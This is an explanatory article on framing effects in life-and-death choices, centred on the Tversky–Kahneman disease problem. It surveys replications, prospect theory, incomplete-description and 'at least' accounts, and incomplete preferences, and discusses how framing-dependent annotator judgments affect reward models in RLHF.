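# Framing-dependent human judgments about lives in value learning: errors or genuine preferences

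## Judgments about lives that change with the wording

A framing effect is a difference in people's choices between different wordings, or frames, of the same options, outcomes and probabilities. Psychologists have documented framing effects since the early 1980s, and one of the best known concerns human lives. When people must choose between two programmes against a deadly disease, they tend to prefer the certain result if the outcomes are described as lives saved (the gain frame), and to take a chance if they are described as deaths (the loss frame). This is a problem for developers who train AI systems on human judgments. They use a person's answer as evidence of what that person wants, but here similar groups of people give opposite answers to what looks like the same question.

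The standard example is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They gave brief questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. Respondents had to imagine that the United States is preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and that scientists have estimated the exact consequences of two programmes to combat it. One group of 152 people chose between programmes A and B, and another group of 155 chose between C and D. A and C are the sure options, while B and D are gambles.

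| Frame | Programme | Outcome as worded | Share choosing it | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | A | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 200 |
| Gain | B | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved; 2/3 probability that no people will be saved | 28% | 1/3 × 600 = 200 |
| Loss | C | 400 people will die | 22% | 600 − 400 = 200 |
| Loss | D | 1/3 probability that nobody will die; 2/3 probability that 600 people will die | 78% | 1/3 × 600 = 200 |

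No participant answered both versions, so the experiment does not show any individual reversing their choice. But 72% took the sure option in the gain frame and 22% took it in the loss frame. If the two groups were alike, at least 50% of their members would therefore have taken the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame.

As the last column shows, all four programmes have 200 expected survivors. Somebody who cares only about that number has no reason to favour either option. A firm preference therefore expresses a risk attitude, which is a preference for or against the gamble itself. Such an attitude need not be a mistake. "Risk aversion is a taste, not an error", writes Gaines (2025) in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*. Gaines adds that in classical theory the taste should not change with the wording.

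That last requirement, that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same choice, is called description invariance. According to McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, many decision researchers consider it "normatively unassailable". McKenzie and colleagues disagree, partly because they doubt that the two frames convey the same information. They also point out that in problems built like this one, the options tie for a person who is exactly neutral about risk, so that person may pick either option in either frame without inconsistency. But a tie alone would not explain why the majorities choose opposite options in the two frames, so something in the wording must also affect the choice.

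The effect has held up in replications, but at a smaller size. A joint replication in 2014 covered 36 samples and 6,344 people, and Gaines puts its estimate at 53% to 67% of the original effect. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries and found a larger effect than the 2014 project had, though it varied considerably between countries. Gaines asked 1,000 Americans a version about reopening a state during the pandemic and found a gap between the frames of only about 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. He had also accidentally made the arithmetic easier to see by writing in the gain frame that 200 "of those 600 people" would be saved. Most of the other pandemic replications he reviews did find the effect. Because its direction is dependable but its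 size varies, a developer could not correct a new set of judgments by subtracting a standard amount for framing. Recruiting experts is not an obvious remedy either, since Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

### Why the answers reverse

The usual explanation is prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people evaluate risky options. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, rather than as final states. In the gain frame, the natural reference point is the forecast that all 600 people will die, so programme A is a gain of 200 lives. In the loss frame, it is a state in which nobody has died, so programme C is a loss of 400 lives.

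The second ingredient is a value function that flattens in both directions away from the reference point. It is concave for gains, so the first 200 lives saved add more value than the next 200, and convex for losses, so the first 200 deaths subtract more value than the next 200. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) write it as a power function in which a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

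With these numbers the disease problem comes out as follows.

- In the gain frame, saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. The gamble is worth 1/3 × 600^0.88, or about 93. That is about 0.88 of the sure option, so the theory predicts programme A.
- In the loss frame, the certain death of 400 people weighs 400^0.88, or about 195, before multiplication by 2.25. The gamble weighs 2/3 × 600^0.88, or about 186, again before multiplication. That is about 0.95 of the sure loss, so the gamble is the lesser evil and the theory predicts programme D.

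The gamble's 0.88 in the gain frame matches the exponent by coincidence. The loss-aversion factor multiplies both sides of the second comparison, so it cancels out. In this calculation, the curvature alone produces the effect in the disease problem, which is often attributed to loss aversion.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the exponent from 25 graduate students' choices about sums of money, and people may not value lives along the same curve. However, any exponent between zero and one predicts the same pair of choices, because the two ratios equal (1/3)^0.12 and (2/3)^0.12, where 0.12 is one minus the exponent, and both stay below one throughout that range. The calculation also omits the theory's claim that people distort probabilities as well as outcomes. Including the median distortions from the 1992 paper leaves the first ratio at about 0.88 and lowers the second to about 0.81, which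 makes the gamble even more attractive in the loss frame.

Prospect theory explains why the answers differ, but not which answer people ought to give, because it doesn't specify whether outcomes should be counted from 600 deaths or from none. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged this in 1981. They compared framing to looking at mountains. A traveller who finds that the relative height of two peaks changes with the vantage point knows that some of the impressions are wrong, even without knowing which. But preferences have no objective standard equivalent to a mountain's true height. Tversky and Kahneman wrote of the disease problem that "it is not obvious which preferences should be abandoned".

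### How the wording gets into a trained system

Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, for instance by asking people which of two answers is better, and train a reward model to predict those judgments. In the third step, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Current training has other stages too, including one that rewards answers a computer can verify. A computer can't verify whether 200 people surviving for certain is better than a one-in-three chance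 of 600 surviving, so training on questions of this kind depends on human judgments, or whatever stands in for them.

Most reward models set the probability of preferring one answer over another at 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between their scores. Suppose a developer fits such a model to the 1981 data and includes the question as well as the answers in its input. To match the 72% of people who chose the sure option in the gain frame, the model has to score that option 0.94 above the gamble. To match the 22% who chose it in the loss frame, the model has to score it 1.27 below. The reward model has then learned the framing effect as though it were part of what people value. Training the language model on those scores can widen the split, because a system trained to maximise its score may give the higher-scoring answer nearly every time, though only 72% of people chose it in the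 gain frame.

Whoever words the questions influences what the system learns. Two developers could ask the same people about the same programmes, one describing them by the number of survivors and the other by the number of deaths, and unintentionally build systems that give opposite advice.

Direct evidence on this is limited. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and then showed them pairs of routes. Some were asked "Which path do you prefer?", some "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and some "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes shifted the answers significantly, the shift was small, and each version had just nine participants. For both altered questions, when the algorithm assumed the matching theory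 of how people choose, the rewards it learned produced good play more often than those learned from the neutral question. The three questions differ in meaning, so this is not a framing effect in the strict sense, but it shows that changing the question can change the learned reward even when the rules of the task stay the same.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has paid too little attention to the step before the reward model. RLHF assumes that each person has a preference and that the question captures it. They sort responses into four types: answers with no preference behind them, preferences constructed on the spot, answers produced by a faulty question, and genuine preferences. They give framing effects as an example of the second type, which they consider a weak signal that calls for better questions and cautious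 interpretation. In their own analysis, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. These were ratings of harm, not choices about lives, but the result suggests that decisions about unstable answers can change what a system learns on a large scale.

### Reproduce, average, correct or leave open

A developer with data like those of 1981 has four broad options. The first is to let the system reproduce the pattern, recommending programme A to an official who asks about lives saved and programme D to one who asks about deaths. This would accurately predict what people say, but the advice would depend on how the request was phrased, and an official who asked both ways could receive two different recommendations for the same epidemic.

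Averaging pools the answers from both frames, so the system gives the same answer whatever the wording. About 143 of the 307 respondents, or 47%, chose a sure option, so the system would lean slightly towards the gamble. That result depends on the two groups having been nearly equal in size. With the same percentages in each frame, the sure option would get a majority if more than 56% of the answers came from the gain frame, and no fact about epidemics determines that proportion. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when someone picks one option in 75% of contexts, a developer can defensibly train on this as a weak preference. But they think a model should not learn variation that follows surface wording, and the disease problem looks like a case of that.

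Correcting the pattern means deciding that some of the answers misrepresent what people want, and there is more than one way to do it. A developer who trusts the answers given in the gain frame would have the system recommend the sure option under both wordings, while one who trusts the loss frame would have it recommend the gamble. A third might treat the whole risk attitude as a product of the wording and have the system count only expected survivors. That system would rate the programmes equally, and would recommend the sure option in either frame if it saved 201 people. Each correction requires a normative assumption about which features of behaviour express values, and developers cannot derive that assumption from the choices alone.

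The system can also leave the question open. It would report to the official that each programme saves 200 people on average, that people's preferences between them shift with the wording, and that the decision depends on how much certainty is worth. This differs from declaring a tie. One extra survivor would break a tie, but a system that leaves the question open might still not rank the programmes. McKenzie and colleagues think human preferences are often incomplete in this way, meaning that for some pairs of options people neither prefer one nor are exactly indifferent. An open answer is less useful to an official who wanted a recommendation, and useless to an automated system that has to act before anyone can reply.

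To choose among these responses, a developer first has to check whether the two wordings tell people the same thing. If they don't, different answers may be reasonable and there is nothing to correct. If they do, the next question is whether the pattern is an error or expresses a value, such as a moral objection to causing losses. What people say when they see both frames and reconsider bears on that question. The developer should settle it before inferring preferences from data that mix the frames and before setting a training target, which is the answer the system is trained to give to a question. The finished model still needs testing with both wordings, because it may respond to the frame even if the target doesn't depend on it.

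## Checking that the two wordings say the same thing

Arithmetically, programmes A and C in the disease problem have the same outcome, and B and D carry the same risks. McKenzie and colleagues call such descriptions logically equivalent, because neither can be true without the other. But they argue that description invariance requires a stricter condition, information equivalence, under which both descriptions give the reader the same information relevant to the choice. If two wordings fail this test, a developer who "corrected" the answers would discard good evidence of what people want.

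The disease problem might fail this stricter test because its sure option mentions only some of the 600 people, readers may not take its numbers as exact, and they may take the wording as a hint about what the writer thinks.

### What the sure option leaves out

The description of Programme A is "200 people will be saved", with no mention of the other 400. The description of Programme C includes the 400 who die but omits the 200 who live. Both frames give the good and bad outcomes of the gamble. People therefore compare a mixed description of the gamble with a description of the sure option that is purely good in the gain frame and purely bad in the loss frame.

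Kühberger (2023) argues in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that this difference may produce the effect. In 1995 he tested the idea by completing the sure option, so that the gain frame also mentioned the 400 people who would not be saved, and the framing effect disappeared. DeKay (2026) reports in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that the effect reversed when Kühberger gave only the negated half of each sure option ("400 people will not be saved" in the gain frame). Druckman combined the two frames in 2001 ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will die") and again found no framing effect. Kühberger points out that it is unclear whether this was because people saw both "saved" and "die" or because they saw both numbers. Gaines's accidental "of those 600 people" may have worked similarly, by making the missing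 400 easier to notice.

Instead of completing the sure option, Kühberger and Tanner (2010) shortened the gamble in four environmental problems, such as contaminated water and a kidney disease in fish. With the standard wording, 30% took the gamble in the gain frame and 61% in the loss frame. When they deleted the part of the gamble in which nothing is saved (or, in the loss frame, nothing is lost), the effect disappeared, with figures of 52% and 48%. When they kept only that part, the figures were 23% and 78%. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China and confirmed the main findings, which also held in further studies where they changed the probabilities or gave one option a better average outcome.

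Prospect theory cannot easily explain these results, because it assigns zero value to an outcome of zero. The words "a 2/3 probability that no people will be saved" therefore add nothing to the gamble's value, and deleting them should make no difference. The curved value function may still contribute to the effect, but it cannot explain why deleting those words removes it.

### Whether 200 means at least 200

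A sentence such as "200 people will be saved" can mean that exactly 200 people will survive, or that at least 200 will. Suppose that people read the numbers in both sure options as minimums. Programme A then saves between 200 and 600 people, and Programme C, under which at least 400 people die, saves between none and 200. The gamble still saves 200 on average. Someone who wants as many survivors as possible should then choose A over B and D over C, so the standard pattern of choices is consistent under this reading.

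Mandel tested this explanation in three experiments in 2014, which *Rationalising Framing Effects* (Fisher, 2020) describes. Adding "exactly" to the numbers in the sure options left no statistically significant framing effect, while adding "at least" produced a large one. Mandel also asked people how they had understood the numbers. About 64% reported reading them as "at least", and only they showed the standard effect.

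The experiment with "exactly" is weaker evidence than it first appears. In Mandel's second study, 58% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame under the ordinary wording. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. With about 38 people in each group, the study could not reliably distinguish the remaining gap of 16 percentage points from zero. Simmons and Nelson (2013) point out in *"Exactly"* that the drop from 32 points to 16 was not significant either. They repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". A colleague of theirs uses "exactly" in an annual classroom demonstration. Over two years, with 250 students, 63% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame.

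Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, got a similar result in German. They put "exactly" before the numbers in the sure option and the probabilities in the gamble, and 52 students answered in both frames. The students chose the sure option 51.9% of the time in the gain frame and 34.6% in the loss frame. Claus and Walch also question Mandel's data on how people read the numbers, because he asked immediately after the choice and people may have picked the reading that justified it. In an earlier experiment, Claus had put unrelated tasks between the two questions. This time 79% said they had read the numbers as exact, and the framing effect appeared both among them and among the others.

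A further experiment by Claus and Walch compared "at most" with "up to". Both phrases set a maximum, which makes the sure option look worse when applied to the 200 people saved and better when applied to the 400 who die. If people were responding only to the range of possible survivors, both phrases should therefore reverse the framing effect. "At most" did reverse it, but "up to" left it in the usual direction, so people must also be responding to something else.

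McKenzie and colleagues also doubt the "at least" explanation, because similar effects occur with sums of money, and few people would understand a sure gain in a gamble as a minimum. Fisher argues that even if people read "200" as "at least 200", their choices are rational only if the words mean that in this context, and philosophers of language disagree about how to decide what they mean. A developer has less need to settle this, because an annotator's answer is about the programme as the annotator understood it, whether or not that reading was correct. If the annotator read "200" as "at least 200", it would be a mistake to record the answer as a judgment about exactly 200 survivors.

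### What a choice of words can reveal

Speakers rarely pick at random between two ways of describing something, so a listener can learn from their choice. McKenzie and colleagues call this information leakage. Their simplest example is a 4-ounce cup holding 2 ounces of water, which is both half full and half empty. In experiments by McKenzie and Nelson, and later by Sher and McKenzie, speakers were more likely to call such a cup "half empty" if it had previously been full. A listener who hears "half empty" has some evidence that the cup was full before, even though "half full" would describe the same amount of water.

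The choice of wording can also reveal the speaker's opinion. In a 1989 study, people playing research supervisors gave a team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie later gave other people a description of either a very impressive or a very unimpressive team and asked them to report its record to a manager. People were more likely to report the number of successes if the team was strong. A supervisor who hears about successes thus has a reason beyond the numbers to think well of the team, so giving it more money need not be a framing error.

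In these experiments, people rate a single thing, such as a cup or a team. McKenzie and colleagues think that leakage is not well established for risky choices, because researchers must show both what leads speakers to choose a frame and that the same circumstances justify the listener's response. Researchers have shown both for the research team, since people describe strong teams by their successes and strong teams are a better use of money. In the disease problem, however, both options come in the same frame. If readers infer from "saved" that the writer is hopeful, the inference applies equally to the gamble and the sure option, and gives them no reason to prefer either.

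Kühberger is more sympathetic to the leakage account. He suggests that "200 people are saved" implies a better result than expected, which would make the sure option attractive. He and Gradl also found that when people evaluated the options separately, the frame affected their opinion of the sure option but had little effect on their opinion of the gamble. Leakage would explain this asymmetry, but so would the missing half of the sure option, so the result doesn't show that people were inferring anything about the writer. A developer can easily weaken any hint by telling annotators that a computer chooses the wording at random.

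### Eighteen descriptions and 81 comparisons

Most experiments on incomplete descriptions changed one or two phrases at a time. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested the combinations systematically. The description of an option can include its good part, its bad part or both. Three versions of the sure option and three of the gamble give nine possible descriptions of the choice in each frame. Comparing every gain-frame description with every loss-frame description gives 81 possible framing effects. In nine of these comparisons the descriptions match, meaning that both frames include the same parts of each option. The standard disease problem is one of the 72 comparisons in which they don't match.

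DeKay and Dou recruited 906 people online and 521 students. Each person saw one of the 18 descriptions and made four choices, about a disease, a drought, a financial investment and a wildfire that threatened animals. The framing effect grew, vanished or reversed depending on which descriptions they compared. Yet some difference between the frames remained after they accounted for what the descriptions included. They also found an effect when both options were fully described in both frames, although earlier researchers had generally found none. However, only 97 people answered in that condition, and the sure option always came first.

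DeKay therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, of whom 477 saw complete descriptions. The sample roughly matched the census on gender, race, region and income, but it contained too many graduates. DeKay randomized the order of the options. The table gives the results for five of the 81 comparisons, with the wording adapted to the 600-person problem.

| Comparison | Gain frame: sure option / gamble | Loss frame: sure option / gamble | Chose gamble, gain frame | Chose gamble, loss frame | Difference (points) |
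|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 saved / both results | 400 die / both results | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 |
| Complete | 200 saved and 400 not saved / both results | 200 do not die and 400 die / both results | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 |
| Enlarged | 200 saved / 2/3 chance that none are saved | 400 die / 1/3 chance that none die | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 |
| Near zero | 200 saved / 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | 400 die / 2/3 chance that 600 die | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 |
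| Reversed | 400 not saved / 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | 200 do not die / 2/3 chance that 600 die | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 |

The differences between +71 and −41 points come from the same underlying choices. In the "enlarged" comparison, the gain frame gives the best part of the sure option and the worst part of the gamble, and the loss frame does the opposite. Most of the difference comes from what each description leaves out, but a researcher who saw only those answers might conclude that people's attitude to risk depends almost entirely on the words "saved" and "die".

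With complete options, the difference fell from 23.7 points to 9.9, or about 42% of its size with the standard options. DeKay and Dou put the remaining share at half in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, a poster covering all three samples, because they measured the difference in log-odds. The remaining difference is unlikely to be chance. In all nine matched comparisons, more people took the gamble in the loss frame than in the gain frame, and the difference was significant in seven. These percentages combine all four problems, though, and only the disease problem concerned human lives. When DeKay analysed the problems separately, the effect with complete options was significant in three of the four.

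DeKay mentions differences in countries, problems and procedures as possible reasons why Kühberger and others found no effect with complete options, but also notes that the earlier studies typically had fewer than 100 people in the relevant conditions. The small samples alone could explain the results. If 25% of people would choose a given option in one frame and 35% in the other, and each person makes one choice, a study needs roughly 330 people per frame for an 80% chance of a significant result. A developer who rewrites a question and tests it on a few dozen annotators could likewise miss a real difference between the frames.

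### Why completing the options should have removed the effect

Two theories explain most of the table, and both imply that its second row should show no difference. In Reyna and Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory, people decide by the gist of the options and use the exact numbers only if the gist doesn't separate them. In the standard gain frame, the gist is a choice between "some people will be saved" and "some people will be saved or no people will be saved". Saving some is better than saving none, so people take the sure option. In the loss frame, the choice is between "some people will die" and "some people will die or no people will die", and the possibility that nobody dies favours the gamble.

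This explains why it matters so much whether the description of the gamble includes a result of zero. Without it, both options reduce to "some people will be saved", so people have no reason to prefer either. If the description includes only the zero result, people see only the contrast between saving some and saving none. Completing the sure option by adding that some people will not be saved introduces an opposing contrast. Saving some people is better than saving none, but failing to save some is worse than failing to save none. These contrasts cancel, so neither frame should lead people to favour either option.

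Tombu and Mandel's explicated valence account is simpler. In this account, people judge each description as good, bad or mixed, and prefer good to mixed and mixed to bad. DeKay and Dou scored a description +1 if it includes only the good part, −1 if only the bad part and 0 if both. The predicted preference for the gamble is the gamble's score minus the sure option's score.

- In the standard problem, the pull is 0 − 1 = −1 in the gain frame and 0 − (−1) = +1 in the loss frame. Half the difference between the frames is 1, which serves as the unit for a standard framing effect.
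- In the enlarged comparison, the pull is −1 − 1 = −2 in the gain frame and 1 − (−1) = +2 in the loss frame, so the predicted effect is 2.
- In the reversed comparison, the signs change places and the prediction is −2.
- With complete options, every score is 0, so the predicted effect is also 0.

The "at least" explanation can lead to the same predictions. If DeKay scores a description +1 when "at least" would raise the expected number of survivors and −1 when it would lower it, the scores are identical. Choices in these experiments therefore cannot show whether people respond to the tone of a description or to an implied minimum. Neither explanation accounts for the 9.9 points that remain with complete options.

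DeKay responds by adjusting the valence scores. Perhaps "400 people will not be saved" sounds less terrible than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" less wonderful than "no people will die". The bad half of the complete sure option would then count for less than the good half in the gain frame, making the option mildly attractive, and for more in the loss frame, making it mildly unattractive. DeKay estimated the size of this adjustment from the data, and it implies that 39% of the standard effect should remain in every matched comparison. After the adjustment, no significant difference between the frames remained. He had not registered this version of the account before collecting the data, which is a reason for caution, but the same adjustment also worked on the two samples from 2024.

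Complete descriptions give people the same numbers in both frames. If DeKay is right, some of the remaining effect comes from the words "not saved" and "not die".

### Rewriting the disease problem

A matched and complete version of the disease problem needs additions only to the sure options, since the gambles already include both results.

| | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved | 200 people will not die and 400 people will die |
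| Gamble | 1/3 probability that all 600 people will be saved and 2/3 probability that none of them will be saved | 1/3 probability that none of the 600 people will die and 2/3 probability that all of them will die |

A developer can turn the original into this version by writing down, for each option, what happens to all 600 people under every possible result. Each sentence then has to include the same parts in the same order in both frames. Here the survivors always come first. Reversing that order for half the annotators, as DeKay did, prevents it from favouring one option, and so does varying which programme comes first.

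Completing the sure option also rules out the "at least" reading, even without the word "exactly". If at least 200 of 600 people survive and at least 400 do not, the numbers can only be 200 and 400. Adding "exactly" does no harm, but the option still needs completing, because "exactly 200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400.

With this wording, a developer should expect a smaller difference between the frames, but still some difference. If the gain-frame and loss-frame groups in DeKay's sample were alike, at least 10% of the choices would depend on the frame. A reward model fitted to DeKay's results for the standard wording, using the same formula as for the 1981 data, would score the sure option 1.16 above the gamble in the gain frame but only 0.10 above it in the loss frame. Fitted to the results for complete options, it would score the sure option 1.10 above the gamble in the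 gain frame and 0.62 above it in the loss frame. A system trained on those latter scores would clearly favour the sure option in both frames, but that depends on how cautious DeKay's participants were. In a group that was almost evenly divided, a gap of 10 percentage points could still produce opposite majorities in the two frames.

The missing half of the sure option and the "at least" reading cannot explain the remaining effect. People might still be taking a hint from the writer's choice of words, though nobody has shown that they do so in choices of this kind. Someone collecting judgments should therefore ask the completed question in both frames and record which frame each person saw. A developer who used only Druckman's mixed wording, with 200 people saved and 400 dying, would have the convenience of a single set of answers but could not tell how many of them would change under another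 complete and accurate description.

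## Whether inconsistent answers show an error

Completing the descriptions shrinks the framing effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose an annotator reads the completed disease problem in both frames, and chooses the sure option when the outcomes are described as people saved but the gamble when they are described as people dying. Many decision researchers would conclude that one of her answers is an error. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) describe such reversals as "contrary to the invariance criterion of rational choice". The conclusion that one answer is an error rests on several premises, and critics have challenged most of them.

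### The argument from description invariance

1. Both frames give the annotator the same information relevant to the choice.
2. Her values rank any two options, so that either one is better or they are exactly equal.
3. By her values, these two options are not exactly equal.
4. A change of wording that adds no relevant information doesn't change how her values rank the options.
5. She chooses the sure option in one frame and the gamble in the other.
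6. Therefore, in one of the frames she chose the option that is worse by her own values.

The argument is appealing because it doesn't depend on what she values. A researcher can conclude that one of her answers is wrong without knowing which. McKenzie and colleagues call this a remarkable feat but think it is usually an illusion.

Kühberger's work on incomplete descriptions challenges premise 1, at least for the standard disease problem. McKenzie and colleagues reject premise 2, which economists call completeness. Premise 3 is false for anyone who cares only about the expected number of survivors. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez rejects premise 4. Premise 5 is a factual claim about one person, and the 1981 experiment could not establish it.

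Completeness has received less attention than the other premises. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman list invariance among the four substantive assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. They class comparability, another name for completeness, as one of the "more technical assumptions". But the argument fails without it, because if her values don't rank the two programmes, she doesn't choose the worse one in either answer.

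### Two choices that together cost ten lives

A pair of decisions about money gives better evidence of error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at both decisions before choosing in each. The first was a choice between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was a choice between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

In a hypothetical case, two regions each have 1,000 people at risk from a disease. An official reads about the northern region's programmes in terms of how many people would be saved (the gain frame) and the southern region's in terms of how many would die (the loss frame).

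| Region | Sure option | Gamble | Took the sure option (money version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 240 people will be saved | 25% chance that 1,000 people will be saved | 84% |
| South | 750 people will die | 75% chance that 1,000 people will die | 13% |

An official who chooses like the majority takes the sure option in the north and the gamble in the south. Adding up the survivors in both regions shows what is wrong with this pair of choices.

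| Combination | Survivors, 25% probability | Survivors, 75% probability | Expected survivors | Chose it (money version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option in the north, gamble in the south | 1,240 | 240 | 490 | 73% |
| Gamble in the north, sure option in the south | 1,250 | 250 | 500 | 3% |

Saving 240 people for certain plus a 75% chance that 1,000 die is worse than a 25% chance of saving 1,000 plus 750 certain deaths. Both combinations have a better outcome with a 25% chance and a worse one with a 75% chance, but the second leaves ten more people alive in each case. Decision theorists therefore say that the second dominates the first, and no attitude to risk can justify choosing the first.

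Yet 73% of the people in the money version chose the dominated combination. Tversky and Kahneman then showed another 86 people the two combinations, already added up, and all of them chose the better one. The pattern persisted with real money. In another group of 126 people, the amounts were a fiftieth of the original, and one participant in ten, selected at random, played for real. In this group, 60% chose the dominated combination and 6% chose the better one.

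The mistake is easier to see if the southern programmes are also described in the gain frame. The certain death of 750 people out of 1,000 means that 250 survive, and a 75% chance that everyone dies is a 25% chance that everyone is saved. The gamble is therefore the same in both regions. The official chooses 240 certain survivors over that gamble in the north, but chooses the gamble over 250 certain survivors in the south.

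This also shows why the original disease problem has no such penalty. If one region used its gain frame and another its loss frame, an official who chose the sure option in the first region and the gamble in the second would save 800 people with probability 1/3 and 200 with probability 2/3. Swapping the two choices would give the same odds. The penalty appears only when the sure option the official accepts saves fewer people than the one the official rejects.

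McKenzie and colleagues concede that this example differs from an ordinary framing effect. The principle that people should not choose dominated options doesn't assume that preferences are complete or that the frames carry the same information, so their objections to description invariance don't apply to it. But the example doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. Taking the sure option in both regions saves 490 people for certain, and taking both gambles saves 500 on average. Neither plan is dominated. An official could therefore repair the inconsistency by becoming cautious in the south or bolder in the north.

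McKenzie and colleagues also doubt that such errors cause much harm outside the laboratory. They borrow psychologist David Funder's distinction between errors, which violate a norm in an artificial task, and mistakes, which have consequences in real life. Tversky and Kahneman calibrated their amounts precisely, and it is unclear how often real decisions have this structure. People may also protect themselves by sticking to an arbitrary choice once they have made it. Someone who accepted 240 certain survivors over the gamble would then accept 250 as well.

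An AI system may not have that protection. If it answers each official in a separate conversation, it has no earlier choice to stick to, and neither official sees the combined result. Across 100 such pairs of regions, a system that always followed the frame would save 1,000 fewer lives in expectation than one that did the opposite. Tversky and Kahneman allow that acting on the most readily available frame can be reasonable for people, because looking for other frames takes mental effort. This excuse is weaker for a system that can easily restate a question in both frames.

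### Preferences that leave options unranked

The dominance example shows that two answers can be wrong in combination, but not that either is wrong by itself. McKenzie and colleagues think that in most framing experiments neither answer is wrong, because people's values are often too imprecise to rank every pair of options. A person might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which buying it stops being worthwhile. Offered a choice between the hat and $14, this person has no preference, and still has none if the offer rises to $15. If they were exactly indifferent between the hat and $14, one extra cent would make them prefer the money.

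In their numerical example, someone considers a point on the first of two attributes worth between two and three points on the second, and has no more precise view than that. If w is this weight, an option with scores (x, y) is worth wx + y.

- Between (5, 5) and (4, 6), the difference is (5w + 5) − (4w + 6) = w − 1. This is positive for every weight between two and three, so (5, 5) is better.
- Between (5, 5) and (4, 7.5), the difference is w − 2.5. This is negative if the weight is 2 and positive if it is 3, so the person's values don't rank the options.

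Raising the 7.5 to 7.6 changes the second difference to w − 2.6, which can still be positive or negative. The two options therefore aren't tied, since a small improvement to one of them would break a tie.

The same can happen with lives. Imagine an official who thinks a 25% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth somewhere between 220 and 280 certain survivors. Neither 240 nor 250 is then clearly better or worse than the gamble. The official can accept 240 in the north or reject 250 in the south without error, but can't defend doing both. Incomplete preferences therefore explain how people could give two reasonable answers and still end up ten lives worse off.

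Clearing the official of error doesn't give a developer a reason to reproduce the official's pattern of choices, though. McKenzie and colleagues accept that when a person's values don't rank two options, the choice between them may be purely arbitrary. Such a choice shows only that the person did not consider the chosen option worse. If a reward model scores the sure option 0.94 above the gamble in the gain frame to fit the 1981 data, it has recorded a preference that may not exist. The model has no way to record that a person's values don't rank two options, because it gives each option a single number, which makes any two options either ranked or exactly tied.

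McKenzie and colleagues also distinguish gaps in a person's values from gaps in knowledge. A gap in values means that the person's values don't settle which option is better. Sometimes they do settle it, but the problem is too complex for the person to work out the answer, and then one of two inconsistent answers is an error. The choices can look the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from them which kind of gap the person has.

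### Bermúdez's defence of rational framing effects

Preferences can also be incomplete because values conflict. McKenzie and colleagues mention Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who felt a duty to leave and fight the Nazis and another to stay with his mother. What each duty required was clear, but he had no principle for deciding between them.

Bermúdez argues in *Rational Framing Effects* (2022) that frames can help people think about such conflicts. One of his examples is Macbeth, who prefers doing his feudal duty to murdering the king, but prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his feudal duty. Macbeth knows that taking the throne and murdering the king are the same act. Each description draws attention to a real reason, and Bermúdez holds that Macbeth's preferences can rationally differ between them. In McKenzie and colleagues' summary of the view, a rational person facing a conflict should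 be able to frame the problem from each side, then compare the perspectives.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Bermúdez's article with replies from other researchers. In one reply, *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, Mandel (2022) calls Bermúdez's case original but unconvincing. He objects that Bermúdez hardly discusses whether the frames in these experiments are equivalent. If they are not, people's different responses to them prove nothing about framing effects or rationality. In *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, Żuradzki (2022) thinks Bermúdez's defence might extend further than Bermúdez assumes, because moral reasons may explain the reversals even in many of the classic experiments.

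Bermúdez applies the idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation. McKenzie and colleagues point out that he doesn't use it to explain simple risky choices, but they suggest how someone might. In the disease problem, a person can reasonably want to guarantee that at least some people survive, or to create a chance that everyone does. The gain frame may draw attention to the guarantee, and the loss frame to the chance.

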